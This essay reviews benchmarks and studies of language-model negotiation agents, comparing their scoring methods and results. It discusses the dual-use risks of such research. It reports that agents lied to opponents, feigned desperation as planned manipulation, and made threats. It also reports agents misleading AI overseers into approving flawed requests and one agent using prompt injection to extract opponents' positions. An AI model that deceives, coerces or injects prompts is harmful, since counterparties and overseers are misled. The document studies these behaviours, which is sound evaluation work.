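Coercion won the slot more often than persuasion did, but it also led to the most failures. Many failures came when the target, often Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise instead of giving in, and the first agent held out for more. The agents had fewer turns in the coercion runs, so longer talks might have prevented some of these failures.

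Deception was the most profitable method because deceivers usually still reached a deal. A platform that monitored only its deal rate could therefore miss lying, since about 87% of negotiations would still end in agreement, whereas threats would cause many to collapse.

The results measure capability more than propensity, since the agents were given orders, but they also provide some evidence about propensity because some models disobeyed. Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in about 0.8% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 0.2%, and both threatened only a bad review or report. Models from some other developers threatened freely. The team did not control for whether the models detected that they were being tested, which could have made them more careful or more reckless.

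### What careful researchers do

Publication is hard to reverse, so the Cooperative AI Foundation advises researchers to consider the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish, and to consult safety-minded colleagues when in doubt. Students on its course also spend 45 minutes going back through the course readings to look for possible harms.

Clifton's 2020 agenda includes a one-paragraph section on the possible downsides of his own research. He worried that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more common and more effective. He also warned against naively applying idealised models of rational behaviour, a practice some historians think did harm in Cold War strategy. He left the question open but called for research into these dangers. In March 2022 he returned to the subject with Sammy Martin, a doctoral student, in a seminar on measuring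 differential progress, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022).

The Center on Long-Term Risk is also worried about dual-use abilities, so it plans to keep its benchmark of research on safe Pareto improvements in-house. AI companies could train on the benchmark to improve their models' general conceptual reasoning, which would serve harmful purposes as well as peaceful ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends a similar limit for the whole field, supporting work that makes AI agents better at games in which everyone can gain, provided that it doesn't advance their general capabilities too much.

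Smith and colleagues, by contrast, released their code and data. Anyone can use the tests to check an agent for coercion before deploying it, but a developer could also use them to train a better manipulator. Whether to release a test depends on which use is more likely. The case for secrecy is stronger for a benchmark of general reasoning, which many companies would like to train on, than for a test of threats, which few respectable companies would want their agents to pass.

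The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded dual-use research despite its caution. It paid £10,000 for a project to extend opponent shaping to more complex games, with the stated aim of avoiding outcomes that are bad for everyone. It also gave Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine $450,000 to study negotiation by language models, including a benchmark that would cover deception. The foundation argued that understanding these abilities could help people defend against models that deceive or coerce. The argument is reasonable, but a funder could make it for almost any study of a dangerous capability, so the foundation's criterion excludes less research than it first appears to.

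### If companies will build these skills anyway

Companies have an obvious reason to build agents that read their opponents well and make believable commitments. If they will do so anyway, a few cautious charities can't delay these skills by much. The forum post *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner* accepts that developers outside the field are already creating the dangerous capabilities. It concludes that cooperative AI researchers should study these capabilities as they emerge and try to steer their development, rather than advance them.

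The Cooperative AI Foundation applies a related test to its grants by asking whether the work is likely to happen without its support. By this test, it should not fund a tougher sales agent, because a software company will. It has more reason to fund work that no single company profits from, such as a shared method for checking an agent's identity. Its 2026 funding call includes stress tests of the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment.

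This reply works well as a guide to what to fund. It is a weaker defence of secrecy, because withholding a result achieves little if a company will find it a few months later. Even a short delay can be useful if someone uses the time to build a safeguard, but researchers would need to know which safeguard to build. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that the importance of seat belts might have been hard to see before the first car accidents.

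### Whether anyone can separate the skills

A more basic objection is that cooperative and coercive skills may be impossible to advance separately. Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach cooperation, but that agents trained this way may also learn to compete and coerce. Smith and colleagues found the skills hard to separate when they tested whether agents could persuade AI overseers to approve flawed requests. Agents told to persuade without inventing anything still made false claims in 57% of runs.

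Dafoe and his co-authors reply that a clean separation may not be necessary. They propose that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit society overall, even if coercive skill also grows. They argue that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, just as two chess players who both train stay about as evenly matched. Gains in cooperative skill add up because each party benefits when the other gets better at finding good deals. When coercive skills are destructive, deterrence may keep both sides from using them, as it has with nuclear weapons. They also point to a long historical trend towards larger cooperative groups, from tribes to cities and states.

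The chess comparison holds only if both players train. If one side gets a much better agent, nothing cancels its advantage. Even when both sides improve equally, they may have spent a lot without gaining on each other, like the two firms that each paid $40 for a negotiating upgrade. Deterrence is also less reassuring than the absence of nuclear war suggests, since the Cuban Missile Crisis could have ended differently and AI agents might face many more such crises. Dafoe and his co-authors present their view as a hypothesis, and they consider when it holds to be an important open question.

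They also suggest looking for tools that help cooperation more than coercion, even if no tool helps only cooperation. Trusted mediators and hardware that verifies observations make honest statements easier to believe without doing the same for lies. Plain, non-binding messages may also be fairly safe, because an agent can ignore them if listening doesn't benefit it. That last suggestion looks weaker after the scheduling tests, in which the targets of deception could have ignored the messages but usually didn't.

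Reputation systems are a more promising case. An agent could use one to build a reputation for carrying out threats, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and then escape punishment for doing so. An agent that wants to be known for keeping its promises has neither problem. It is still unknown how far such differences can tilt development towards cooperation, and the Cooperative AI Foundation is seeking research on how much of this differential progress is possible.

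## What tests of two-party price bargaining measure

In most tests of LLM negotiators, a buyer and a seller haggle over one price, and the tester records whether they agreed and who did better. These tests don't try to separate cooperative skills from coercive ones.

### Four choices behind every score

To build such a test, the tester decides what each side knows, how the two make offers, whom the agent faces and how to score the outcome. For the bicycle, the tester would give the seller a reservation value of $40 and the buyer one of $70, without telling either agent the other's value. The protocol sets who makes the first offer, how many rounds they have and what counts as a binding offer. The opponent can be another language model or a program with fixed rules.

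The simplest score is the deal rate, but it can rank a worse bargainer above a better one. Imagine two selling agents, Pushover and Haggler. Each meets 100 buyers who would pay up to $70 and 50 who would pay at most $35. Pushover accepts every buyer's first offer, which is $45 from the first group and $30 from the second. Haggler holds out for $60. Eventually 80 buyers in the first group pay it, and nobody in the second group buys.

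| | Pushover | Haggler |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed, out of 150 | 150 | 80 |
| Seller's total profit | $0 | $1,600 |
| Buyers' total gain | $2,750 | $800 |
| Combined gain | $2,750 | $2,400 |

Pushover has a perfect deal rate, but its principal would have earned as much without trading. A tester therefore has to score the cases where a deal is worth making separately from those where it isn't. Haggler is the better agent to hire, but the last row shows that buyers and sellers together did better with Pushover, because Haggler lost 20 sales that were worth making.

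Early tests used other scores, which had their own problems. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played three games. In the first, two players divided $100 and lost everything if they failed to agree. In the second, they traded two kinds of resource. In the third, one player sold the other an item for play money. The item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each ordered pair of models played each game 60 times.

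Bianchi and colleagues reported average payoffs for all three games and win rates for the first two. A player won by ending up with more than the other, so a player who accepted $40 of the $100 lost, even though they would have got nothing without a deal. Ties were left out of the win rate, including games in which talks collapsed and both players got nothing.

The two scores, win rate and average gain, could also rank models differently. When GPT-4 moved second in the swapping game, it beat Claude 2.1 in 76% of decisive games and gained 1.38 units on average. When Claude 2.1 moved second, it won 72% of decisive games but gained 2.45 units on average. A more serious flaw in the game as a test of negotiation was that every unit counted the same, so no swap could leave both players better off.

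### An opponent whose secrets the tester knows

Results against a live opponent are hard to interpret. If a seller gets only $45 for a bicycle, it may have bargained badly or met a tough buyer. In one NegotiationArena game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 an even split of $100. GPT-3.5 replied that both players should give $50, although it had no money to give. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake but then raised its offer to $60, so GPT-3.5 got a better offer because it was confused.

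*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by replacing the live opponent with a program. Its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, gives the program a hidden type, which consists of its reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent has to infer the type from prices and messages, but the tester knows both the type and every rule the program follows.

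When the program makes a counteroffer, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + random noise.

If the program is selling the bicycle with a limit of $40, last asked $80 and has a λ of 0.25, its next price is about $70. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ, and an aggressive stance lowers it. The program also concedes less to an agent that has been conceding a lot. It never moves past its limit or takes back a concession. It is more likely to accept an offer that is generous or comes late, but it never accepts a loss.

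The programs come in six kinds. Four cover the combinations of two features, which are whether prices depend mostly on the hidden type or on the agent's recent moves, and whether messages give reliable hints about the program's stance. The fifth has noisy prices and weak hints, and the sixth bargains hard. Zhang and colleagues put each kind in three situations: an ordinary sale, a sale in which the program is in more of a hurry, and a case where no worthwhile deal exists. Each combination of program and situation had 100 negotiations, so every agent faced the same 1,800 cases, half as buyer and half as seller.

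The main score is surplus efficiency. For the N cases in which a worthwhile deal exists, it is

SE = (1/N) × Σ (uᵢ / Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is the surplus in case i and uᵢ is the agent's gain, which is zero if there is no deal. This equals the deal rate multiplied by the average surplus share in completed deals. Among the buyers who would pay $70, Haggler closes 80% of sales and gets two thirds of the surplus in each, so its surplus efficiency is 53%. Pushover's is 17%.

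Zhang and colleagues tested 13 LLM agents, including leading models from the major developers. As baselines, they used three simple rules under which an agent concedes 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Surplus efficiency | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Belief error | Cases with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% | 0.222 | 0% |
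| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 0.218 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 64.1% | 0.271 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 60.6% | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% | 0.247 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Rule conceding 30% | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% | – | 0% |
| Rule conceding 1% | 27.3% | 92.2% | 29.6% | – | 0% |

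The other six models had surplus efficiencies between 53% and 66%. All the models closed at least 95% of worthwhile deals except GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that did worse than even the least flexible rule. The rest therefore differ mainly in the prices they negotiated. On a bicycle with $30 of surplus, the shares in the table would give Doubao about $15.70 per deal and Claude Opus 4.6 about $21.

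A serious violation means breaking the price bounds, offering or accepting a price beyond the agent's own limit, or making an invalid move. Seven models committed none, and Qwen3.6-Plus committed them most often, in 2.1% of cases. GLM-5.1 got the best prices in completed deals but broke a rule in 1.3% of cases, which might deter a principal whose limit is absolute. When no worthwhile deal existed, almost every model never agreed to one, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed in about one in 600 cases.

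These differences can add up to a lot of money. In a version where the agent buys goods to resell, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 scenarios, against $48,776 for the best fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products. The ranking of the eleven models tested on this version stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be an identical order), which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one set of prices. But both versions use the same simulated bargainers, so the agreement is little evidence of how the models would do against people or other models.

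### Messages that make agents concede

In TERMS-Bench, the program sets a price, then a tone, and GPT-5.2 writes the message last. The message can therefore reveal the program's stance but can't change its offer. An ideal negotiator would use the reliable hints in these messages and ignore the rest, so hints could only help it.

All 13 models captured less surplus from programs whose messages carried reliable hints than from matched programs whose messages revealed little. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically significant for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle. The loss was smaller in the Amazon version, where agents also saw a typical price for the product, which gave them firmer evidence than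 tone.

In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found a related weakness. Agents that pretended to be desperate raised their payoffs by about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. One buyer, also played by GPT-4, wrote that it was "in such a bind" and would be "forever grateful" for a lower price. In its private reasoning, it planned to show desperation to get a better deal.

NegotiationArena could reward this trick because its opponents were language models, which could be swayed by a plea. TERMS-Bench can't, because the formulas that set the program's prices and acceptances ignore what the agent writes. An agent that lies, flatters or threatens does exactly as well as one that makes the same offers politely. TERMS-Bench can therefore measure how well an agent resists persuasion but not how well it persuades, and an agent's score doesn't show whether it would deceive a real buyer.

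### Knowing the odds and using them

Agents in TERMS-Bench also report their beliefs about the program's limit, urgency and stance, and the belief error in the table is the average error across all three. For every leading model, this error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds of prices and messages that should have reduced it, mainly because the models misjudged stance.

Models with more accurate beliefs did not reliably get better deals either. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest, yet Gemini captured more surplus than Grok. This may be because a model's stated beliefs differ from its internal ones, as Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu found with their probes.

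To find out why agents were failing to capture surplus, Zhang and colleagues compared each agent with a reference strategy, which a computer calculated by working backwards through the game using the program's exact rules. They also gave some agents help, first by telling them the correct probabilities for the program's type, given everything that had happened so far. This closed 18% of the gap to the reference strategy for Grok 4.20 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.7, while GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the probabilities.

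When the agents were then told the program's actual type, Grok closed the rest of its gap. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference strategy, which is possible because the calculation used rounded values. GPT-4o-mini still had 98% of its gap left, so it apparently can't turn correct information into good offers. The stronger models apparently can when they know the type, but not when they know only the probability of each type. Some of the gap that remains without that knowledge is unavoidable, because a real buyer doesn't announce his limit and even a perfect reasoner would do worse without knowing it.

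Negotiation in general has no reference answer to score an agent against. Nobody can check whether $52 was the right price for the bicycle the way a mathematician can check a proof. Nash's solution gives $55 because it treats both sides equally, but a seller's agent told to get the highest price it can should aim higher. TERMS-Bench has a best strategy only because its opponents follow fixed rules, and that strategy might do badly against a buyer that follows different ones.

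### Five models in a tournament

Bergemann and colleagues instead had models bargain with one another in their simulator, which keeps binding offers separate from messages. Five models from 2025 each played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, 400 where a deal was worthwhile and 200 where it wasn't, for 15,000 negotiations in total.

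| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the surplus in both roles and also closed the most deals. Haggler also bargained hard but lost more sales. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round, the fastest of the five sellers. For a bicycle that cost it $40, that would mean asking about $122, then $77, then $57, which is still above the even split of $55.

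Of the five buyers, o3 conceded most slowly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and finished in the fewest rounds, but had the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate. Bergemann and colleagues read these results as price discrimination, in which a seller finds out what each buyer will pay and charges accordingly. A buyer that concedes quickly shows the seller early what it will pay.

o3's high opening price plausibly helped it, but the tournament did not test this directly. It compared only five models, and other differences between them could also have helped o3. A tester could isolate the effect of the opening price by making the same model open at two, three and four times its cost and leaving everything else unchanged.

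According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale University promoted the research in December 2026 as giving "some of the clearest answers yet" about which AI system comes out ahead. The research covers five models that were well over a year old by then, and each model's result depends on which others took part. As a seller, o3 got 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% against a copy of itself. If Bergemann and colleagues had entered five copies of o3 instead of five different models, its average as a seller would have been much lower, even though its skill would be the same.

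Scores also depend on how much surplus there is to divide. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17% of the surplus when its own reservation value was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest fifth, where the surplus was usually larger. o3's share ranged only from 44% to 50%. A benchmark made up mostly of expensive goods would therefore understate the gap between the two models.

A test's design can even give one role an advantage over the other. Sellers got 63% of the surplus on average in this tournament. In NegotiationArena, most sales closed nearer the seller's cost, and GPT-4 bought at an average price of 41 when the even split was 50. The seller named the first price in both tests, so moving first can't explain the difference by itself. The models, prompts and available information also differed. In the tournament, agents could look up an item's past prices, and the designers set every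 seller's cost below the lowest of them. A price that looked normal for the item therefore gave the seller a profit, while many buyers had little to gain from it.

### What buyers want besides a low price

A buyer who wanted a particular camera may not be happy with a bargain on a different one. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgoraBench, which tries to score how well a deal matches what the buyer wanted. It has nine settings. The simplest is an ordinary sale of one product. The other eight allow either side to misrepresent facts, such as the product's quality. They form four pairs, each with one version for a single product and one for several. One pair adds no other conditions, and the other three add a monopoly seller, payment by instalments, and a seller with a bad reputation, respectively.

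The MERIT score adds three parts with nearly equal weights. Consumer surplus is the buyer's share of the surplus. Negotiation power is the drop from the seller's first asking price to the final price, divided by the difference between the first asking price and the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio measures how similar the description of what the buyer got is to the description of what it wanted. Oh and colleagues also feed this score back to models to improve their bargaining.

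MERIT's weights were chosen to match the judgements of 180 people who read pairs of negotiations and picked the better one. MERIT predicted these choices better than profit alone, with an area under the ROC curve (a measure of accuracy) of 0.80 against 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. So people seem to value more than the price. But they were judging other people's imaginary purchases, and might have cared more about the price if they had been paying it.

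A buyer's negotiation power also rises when the seller opens with a higher price, even if the buyer ends up paying the same amount. Suppose a buyer gets the bicycle for $50. If the seller first asked $80, the buyer's negotiation power is 30/40, or 0.75. If the seller first asked $100, it is 50/60, or 0.83. Shoppers may well enjoy the bigger discount, but a principal who wants to save money gains nothing from it.

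Varying the settings can show whether a model responds sensibly to its circumstances. Buyers should do worse against a monopolist, and they did. Deal rates fell by 3 percentage points with one product and 9 with several. The effect of deception is less clear. Oh and colleagues report that allowing it raised deal rates by about 11 percentage points over the ordinary sale. But with single products, where deception is the only change, the average deal rate was 78.4% without it and 78.6% with it. The rise appears only with several products, so it probably comes from the extra choice. AgoraBench scores only buyers, so it doesn't measure what deceived sellers lose.

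### How much of the score belongs to the prompt

All five models in the tournament had the same expert advice in their prompts, so their ranking measures how well they use that advice. The last-placed model might do better with advice that suits it.

The method for choosing offers can matter more than the model. In AgoraBench, Oh and colleagues replaced the buyer's own offers with a fixed schedule that rises from 50% to 100% of its budget, so the model wrote only the accompanying text. Across six models bargaining over single products against a DeepSeek seller, the average deal rate fell from 96% to 36%, largely because the impatient seller left before the buyer's offers became acceptable.

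The wording of agents' instructions may affect negotiating outcomes less than the choice of model does. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, and researchers re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model had the larger effect, but that comparison depends on which instructions they tried, and all the models were versions of Claude.

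In the MIT competition where warm agents did better than cold ones, entrants competed to write the best prompt for a negotiating agent. Walsh, writing for the university's business school, reports that aggressive agents could still get strong terms when they reached a deal. The advantage of warmth can be consistent with o3's success, because a high opening price isn't the same as a hostile manner, and o3 conceded quickly after its opening offer. Walsh also reports that prompt injection, or text that tries to override another model's instructions, could be highly effective. An agent that wins this way has found a security flaw in its opponent, but a benchmark that measures only prices would count the win as good bargaining.

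### Value created and value taken

Every model in the tournament played every other in both roles, so the mean of the ten average surplus shares in the table had to be 50%, however good the models were. A model could create value only by closing a worthwhile deal that would otherwise have failed.

Bergemann and colleagues ranked the models by surplus share multiplied by deal rate, so a high score can reflect better prices, more deals or both. As sellers, o3 scored 74% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 46%. With o3's deal rate and its own surplus share, DeepSeek-V3 would have scored only 47%, so nearly all of o3's lead came from charging buyers higher prices. The leading models in TERMS-Bench also differed mainly in the prices they got, since nearly all of them closed almost every worthwhile deal. These differences in surplus efficiency matter to the models' principals, but society as a whole gains little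 from them.

A high-scoring model can also do harm that its score leaves out, because the ranking uses only the 400 listings where a deal was worthwhile. In the other 200, the right outcome was no sale, yet o3 as buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below cost 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself sold at a loss to o3 much less often. Each of these sales destroyed value, because the seller lost more than the buyer gained. Bergemann and colleagues report these sales separately, as seller errors. Zhang and colleagues could not have found this behaviour, because their simulated sellers never accept a loss.

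A tester could measure value created by dividing both parties' combined gains by the total surplus available, and subtracting the losses from sales that should not have happened. Pushover would beat Haggler on this measure. But a high score wouldn't prove that the agents were skilled. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, two rational parties with private information miss 44% of the deals worth making, whereas the models in the tournament missed about 6%. The two cases are not directly comparable, partly because the models could look up past prices. Still, the models may have agreed so often because they held out less than expert bargainers would in theory. If so, better bargaining could lead to fewer deals.

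In all these tests, most of the bargaining is over a single price, so agents have few ways to create value. An agent that is good at finding trades like Bill's book for Jack's pen would have no chance to use that skill.

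## What tests with many issues, many parties and human rivals show

Parties to a contract can trade one issue for another, as Bill and Jack traded belongings, instead of meeting halfway on each. Suppose an employer and a job candidate disagree about how many of four weekdays she may work from home and how many months, up to four, she may delay her start. She gets 20 points for each day at home and 5 for each month of delay. The employer gets 5 points for each of the four days she works in the office and 20 for each month of delay she gives up. Neither gets anything if they fail to agree.

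| Agreement | Candidate | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days at home, start in two months | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Four days at home, start now | 80 | 80 | 160 |

In the second deal, each party gets its way on the issue it cares about more, and both gain 30 points. The parties split the surplus equally in both deals, so a test that scored only shares would rate the two deals the same. It would also rank a candidate who got 60 points out of 100 above one who got 80 out of 160.

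Different forecasts can also make a trade worthwhile. Suppose an inventor thinks regulators are 80% likely to approve her device, and the company licensing it thinks they are 20% likely to. She then expects a $100,000 bonus payable on approval to be worth $80,000 on average, while the company expects it to cost $20,000. If she accepts the bonus in place of $50,000 upfront, each side expects to gain $30,000. They can't both be right about the odds, so they can't both gain that much on average.

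### Creating surplus and claiming it

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that uses cases from business school negotiation courses. The cases include job offers, a licence with a bonus for approval, and sales where only the price is negotiable. Two parties with private instructions exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds.

The team started with 326 models, of which 232 ran reliably, and tested whether these could recognise when no deal was possible. In the test, the buyer insisted on complete freedom to change how a site was used, and the seller would sell only if its current use continued, so no price could satisfy both. Only 149 models walked away in all six attempts. After further checks and the addition of some newer models, the final group had 13. The benchmark results therefore come from a selected group of fairly competent negotiators.

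In the first test, two copies of the same model bargained with each other in a job negotiation, a setup called self-play. Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the largest possible surplus the copies created. In the example above, meeting halfway would score 62.5%. Twenty-three pairs of business students averaged 87.4%. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 scored significantly higher than the students, and six models scored significantly lower.

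In the second test, different models played each other, and the team ranked them by surplus share. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, including how often each lied across all the test's scenarios.

| Model | Surplus created in self-play | Rank with several issues | Rank on price alone | Lies per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 7 | 7 | 40 |
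| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 8 | 3 | 34 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2% | 9 | 12 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 1 | 11 | 27 |

Claude Opus 4.5 came first when there were several issues and eleventh when there was only a price. Many of the models were too close to rank with confidence, but this reversal is probably real, because Opus did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with several issues and significantly worse with only a price. Opus also created less surplus in self-play than the students did. A company choosing an agent to negotiate supply contracts might therefore learn little from a price-only ranking, and even the ranking with several issues would not show how much surplus the agent creates.

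The ranking assigns each model a skill score, θ, estimated from all its results at once. The first party's expected surplus share is

1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = (θ₁ − θ₂) + γx + φ.

Here γ is the effect of speaking first, x is 1 if the first party speaks first and −1 if the second does, and φ is the advantage of the first party's role in that scenario. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 0.22, and ERNIE 4.5 the lowest, −0.36. With no advantage from role or speaking order, GPT-5's expected share of the surplus would be 64% against ERNIE 4.5 and 52% against Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the second-highest score.

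Speaking first was a slight handicap, with the first speaker's expected share at 47% when the models were equally skilled and had equally good roles. In Rubinstein's model the first proposer has the advantage, but the agent that speaks first in a chat doesn't have to make the first offer.

This formula comes from a revision of the paper. The February 2026 version assumed that the difference between the parties' shares follows a normal distribution, which allows impossible results, such as one party getting more than the whole surplus. The revision uses a distribution that stays between 0 and 100%, and allows for results that vary more in some scenarios than in others. The self-play averages and main figures on lying stayed the same, but the team softened its conclusion. It claimed "AGI-level performance" in February, and now concludes that several leading agents are competitive with trained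 human negotiators but still make mistakes in arithmetic and following instructions.

### When extra reasoning costs deals

Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a framework for private reasoning. Before each message, the model summarises the offers so far, infers what the other side wants, and then plans its next move. In self-play, the framework significantly increased the surplus that six models created. Without the planning step, it helped only three. GPT-5 was already close to the maximum and barely improved.

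However, these averages include only completed deals. With the framework, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash raised their average from 75% to 86% of the possible surplus, but they completed 12 of 20 negotiations instead of all 20. If a missing deal counts as zero, their average fell from 75% to 52%. On the same basis, Grok 3 fell from 81% to 72%, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 76% to 90%. The team counted a deal only if both agents recorded the same terms, so some of the missing deals may be clerical failures, though a principal would still have no usable contract.

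The framework also made GPT-4.1 a less reliable agent. Against other models, its rate of lying rose from 33 to 46 per 100 messages, and the share of its deals that were worse for it than walking away rose from about 2% to 7%.

### GPT-5 against business students

In 68 negotiations over a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus and the students got 39.7%. The negotiations were balanced for who spoke first and for whether GPT-5 used the framework, but GPT-5 was always the buyer. In a different price scenario, the team's estimates imply that one role would get about 62% of the surplus even if both models were equally skilled. The property sale may not favour the buyer as much, but the study can't separate GPT-5's skill from any advantage of buying.

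The comparison over a job offer is fairer because students played both roles. In 40 balanced negotiations, the students got 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5, using the framework, got 46.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. The students were near the end of a semester-long course, and their instructors had just coached them on trading across issues. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professionals, but all the students in this study came from one school.

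There is fairly good evidence that GPT-5 could negotiate about as well as trained people, and weaker evidence that it could beat them. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may do better.

### What lying and a warm manner earn

In PieArena, an AI judge used the transcripts to count each agent's lies and rate its reputation. The team checked these judgements against those of other models and people. In 3,270 completed deals over several issues, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get more of the surplus. A lying gap of one standard deviation was associated with a gain of 1.9 percentage points, while a similarly large advantage in reputation was associated with a loss of 1.8 points.

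These are correlations, and they leave out negotiations that failed, so they don't show that lying raises an agent's earnings overall. Each negotiation also stood alone, so an agent's reputation couldn't affect later deals. If lying earned an agent an extra $1.90 on each deal with a $100 surplus, but one time in 20 also made it lose a future deal worth $50, the average loss of $2.50 would outweigh the gain.

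Several models lied more when only a price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 lies per 100 messages to 50, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator discussing only price has few arguments besides claims that are hard to check, such as a rival's quote. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't fit this explanation, since its rate fell from 48 to 24.

The models also differed in how reliably they followed instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final record in only 68% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 62%, often because they added an explanation to otherwise correct terms. The added text would be a minor fault in conversation, but it might cause a company's software to reject the contract.

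PieArena varied the models and kept their basic instructions the same. The MIT competition in which warm agents did well instead ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had 253 entrants from more than 50 countries write the instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 120,000 of the competition's negotiations, fewer than the 180,000 that PYMNTS later reported. Each agent faced every other agent in a chair sale, a landlord-tenant negotiation and a job offer. The scoring combined the value an agent claimed, the total value created, the impression it made on the other agent, and how quickly the two agreed.

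GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, and when there were several issues they also earned more points and created more value. They earned fewer points per completed deal than cold agents, but their extra deals more than made up for this.

Warm agents may have earned less per deal on average because they closed difficult, lower-scoring deals that cold agents lost, rather than because they conceded more. Dominant agents earned more points in completed deals over several issues, but they created less value with the other side. Vaccaro and colleagues treated warmth and dominance as separate traits, so an agent could be both friendly and firm. They found no sign that combining the two traits had any additional effect.

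The agent that claimed the most value used an attack that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then applied pressure whenever they offered less than those positions allowed. It didn't win, because the competition also counted the other agents' ratings, and its ratings were among the lowest 4%. The agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large firms.

The overall winner told its agent to prepare thoroughly before negotiating and to protect its plans from the other side. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and the impression it left. Since every agent used the same small model, the competition can't show how well either approach would work with stronger ones.

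### Markets with three or more traders

With three or more parties, an agent has to choose whom to deal with, and a rival can break up an agreement by offering better terms. Suppose any two of three firms can win a $90 contract together. If A and B plan to split it evenly, C can offer A $50 and keep $40, and then B can outbid C. Any split can be broken up this way, because preventing it would require every pair of firms to get at least $90 between them, which adds up to $135 for all three.

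Most tests of LLM agents with several parties are simpler. Agents compete for partners, but each trade is still between two of them.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, used a game in which three players trade coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. The players take turns proposing trades, nine in total, without conversation. If both other players accept a proposal, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

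The researchers recruited 216 people, who could earn their trading gains in cash, and put them in groups of three. They gave the same starting positions to groups of LLM agents and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent starts with every set of values the other players might have and rules out those that don't fit the trades they have accepted or refused. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

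In the three-colour version, the people achieved 59% of the largest possible surplus, GPT-4o 62% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42%. The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% across the versions.

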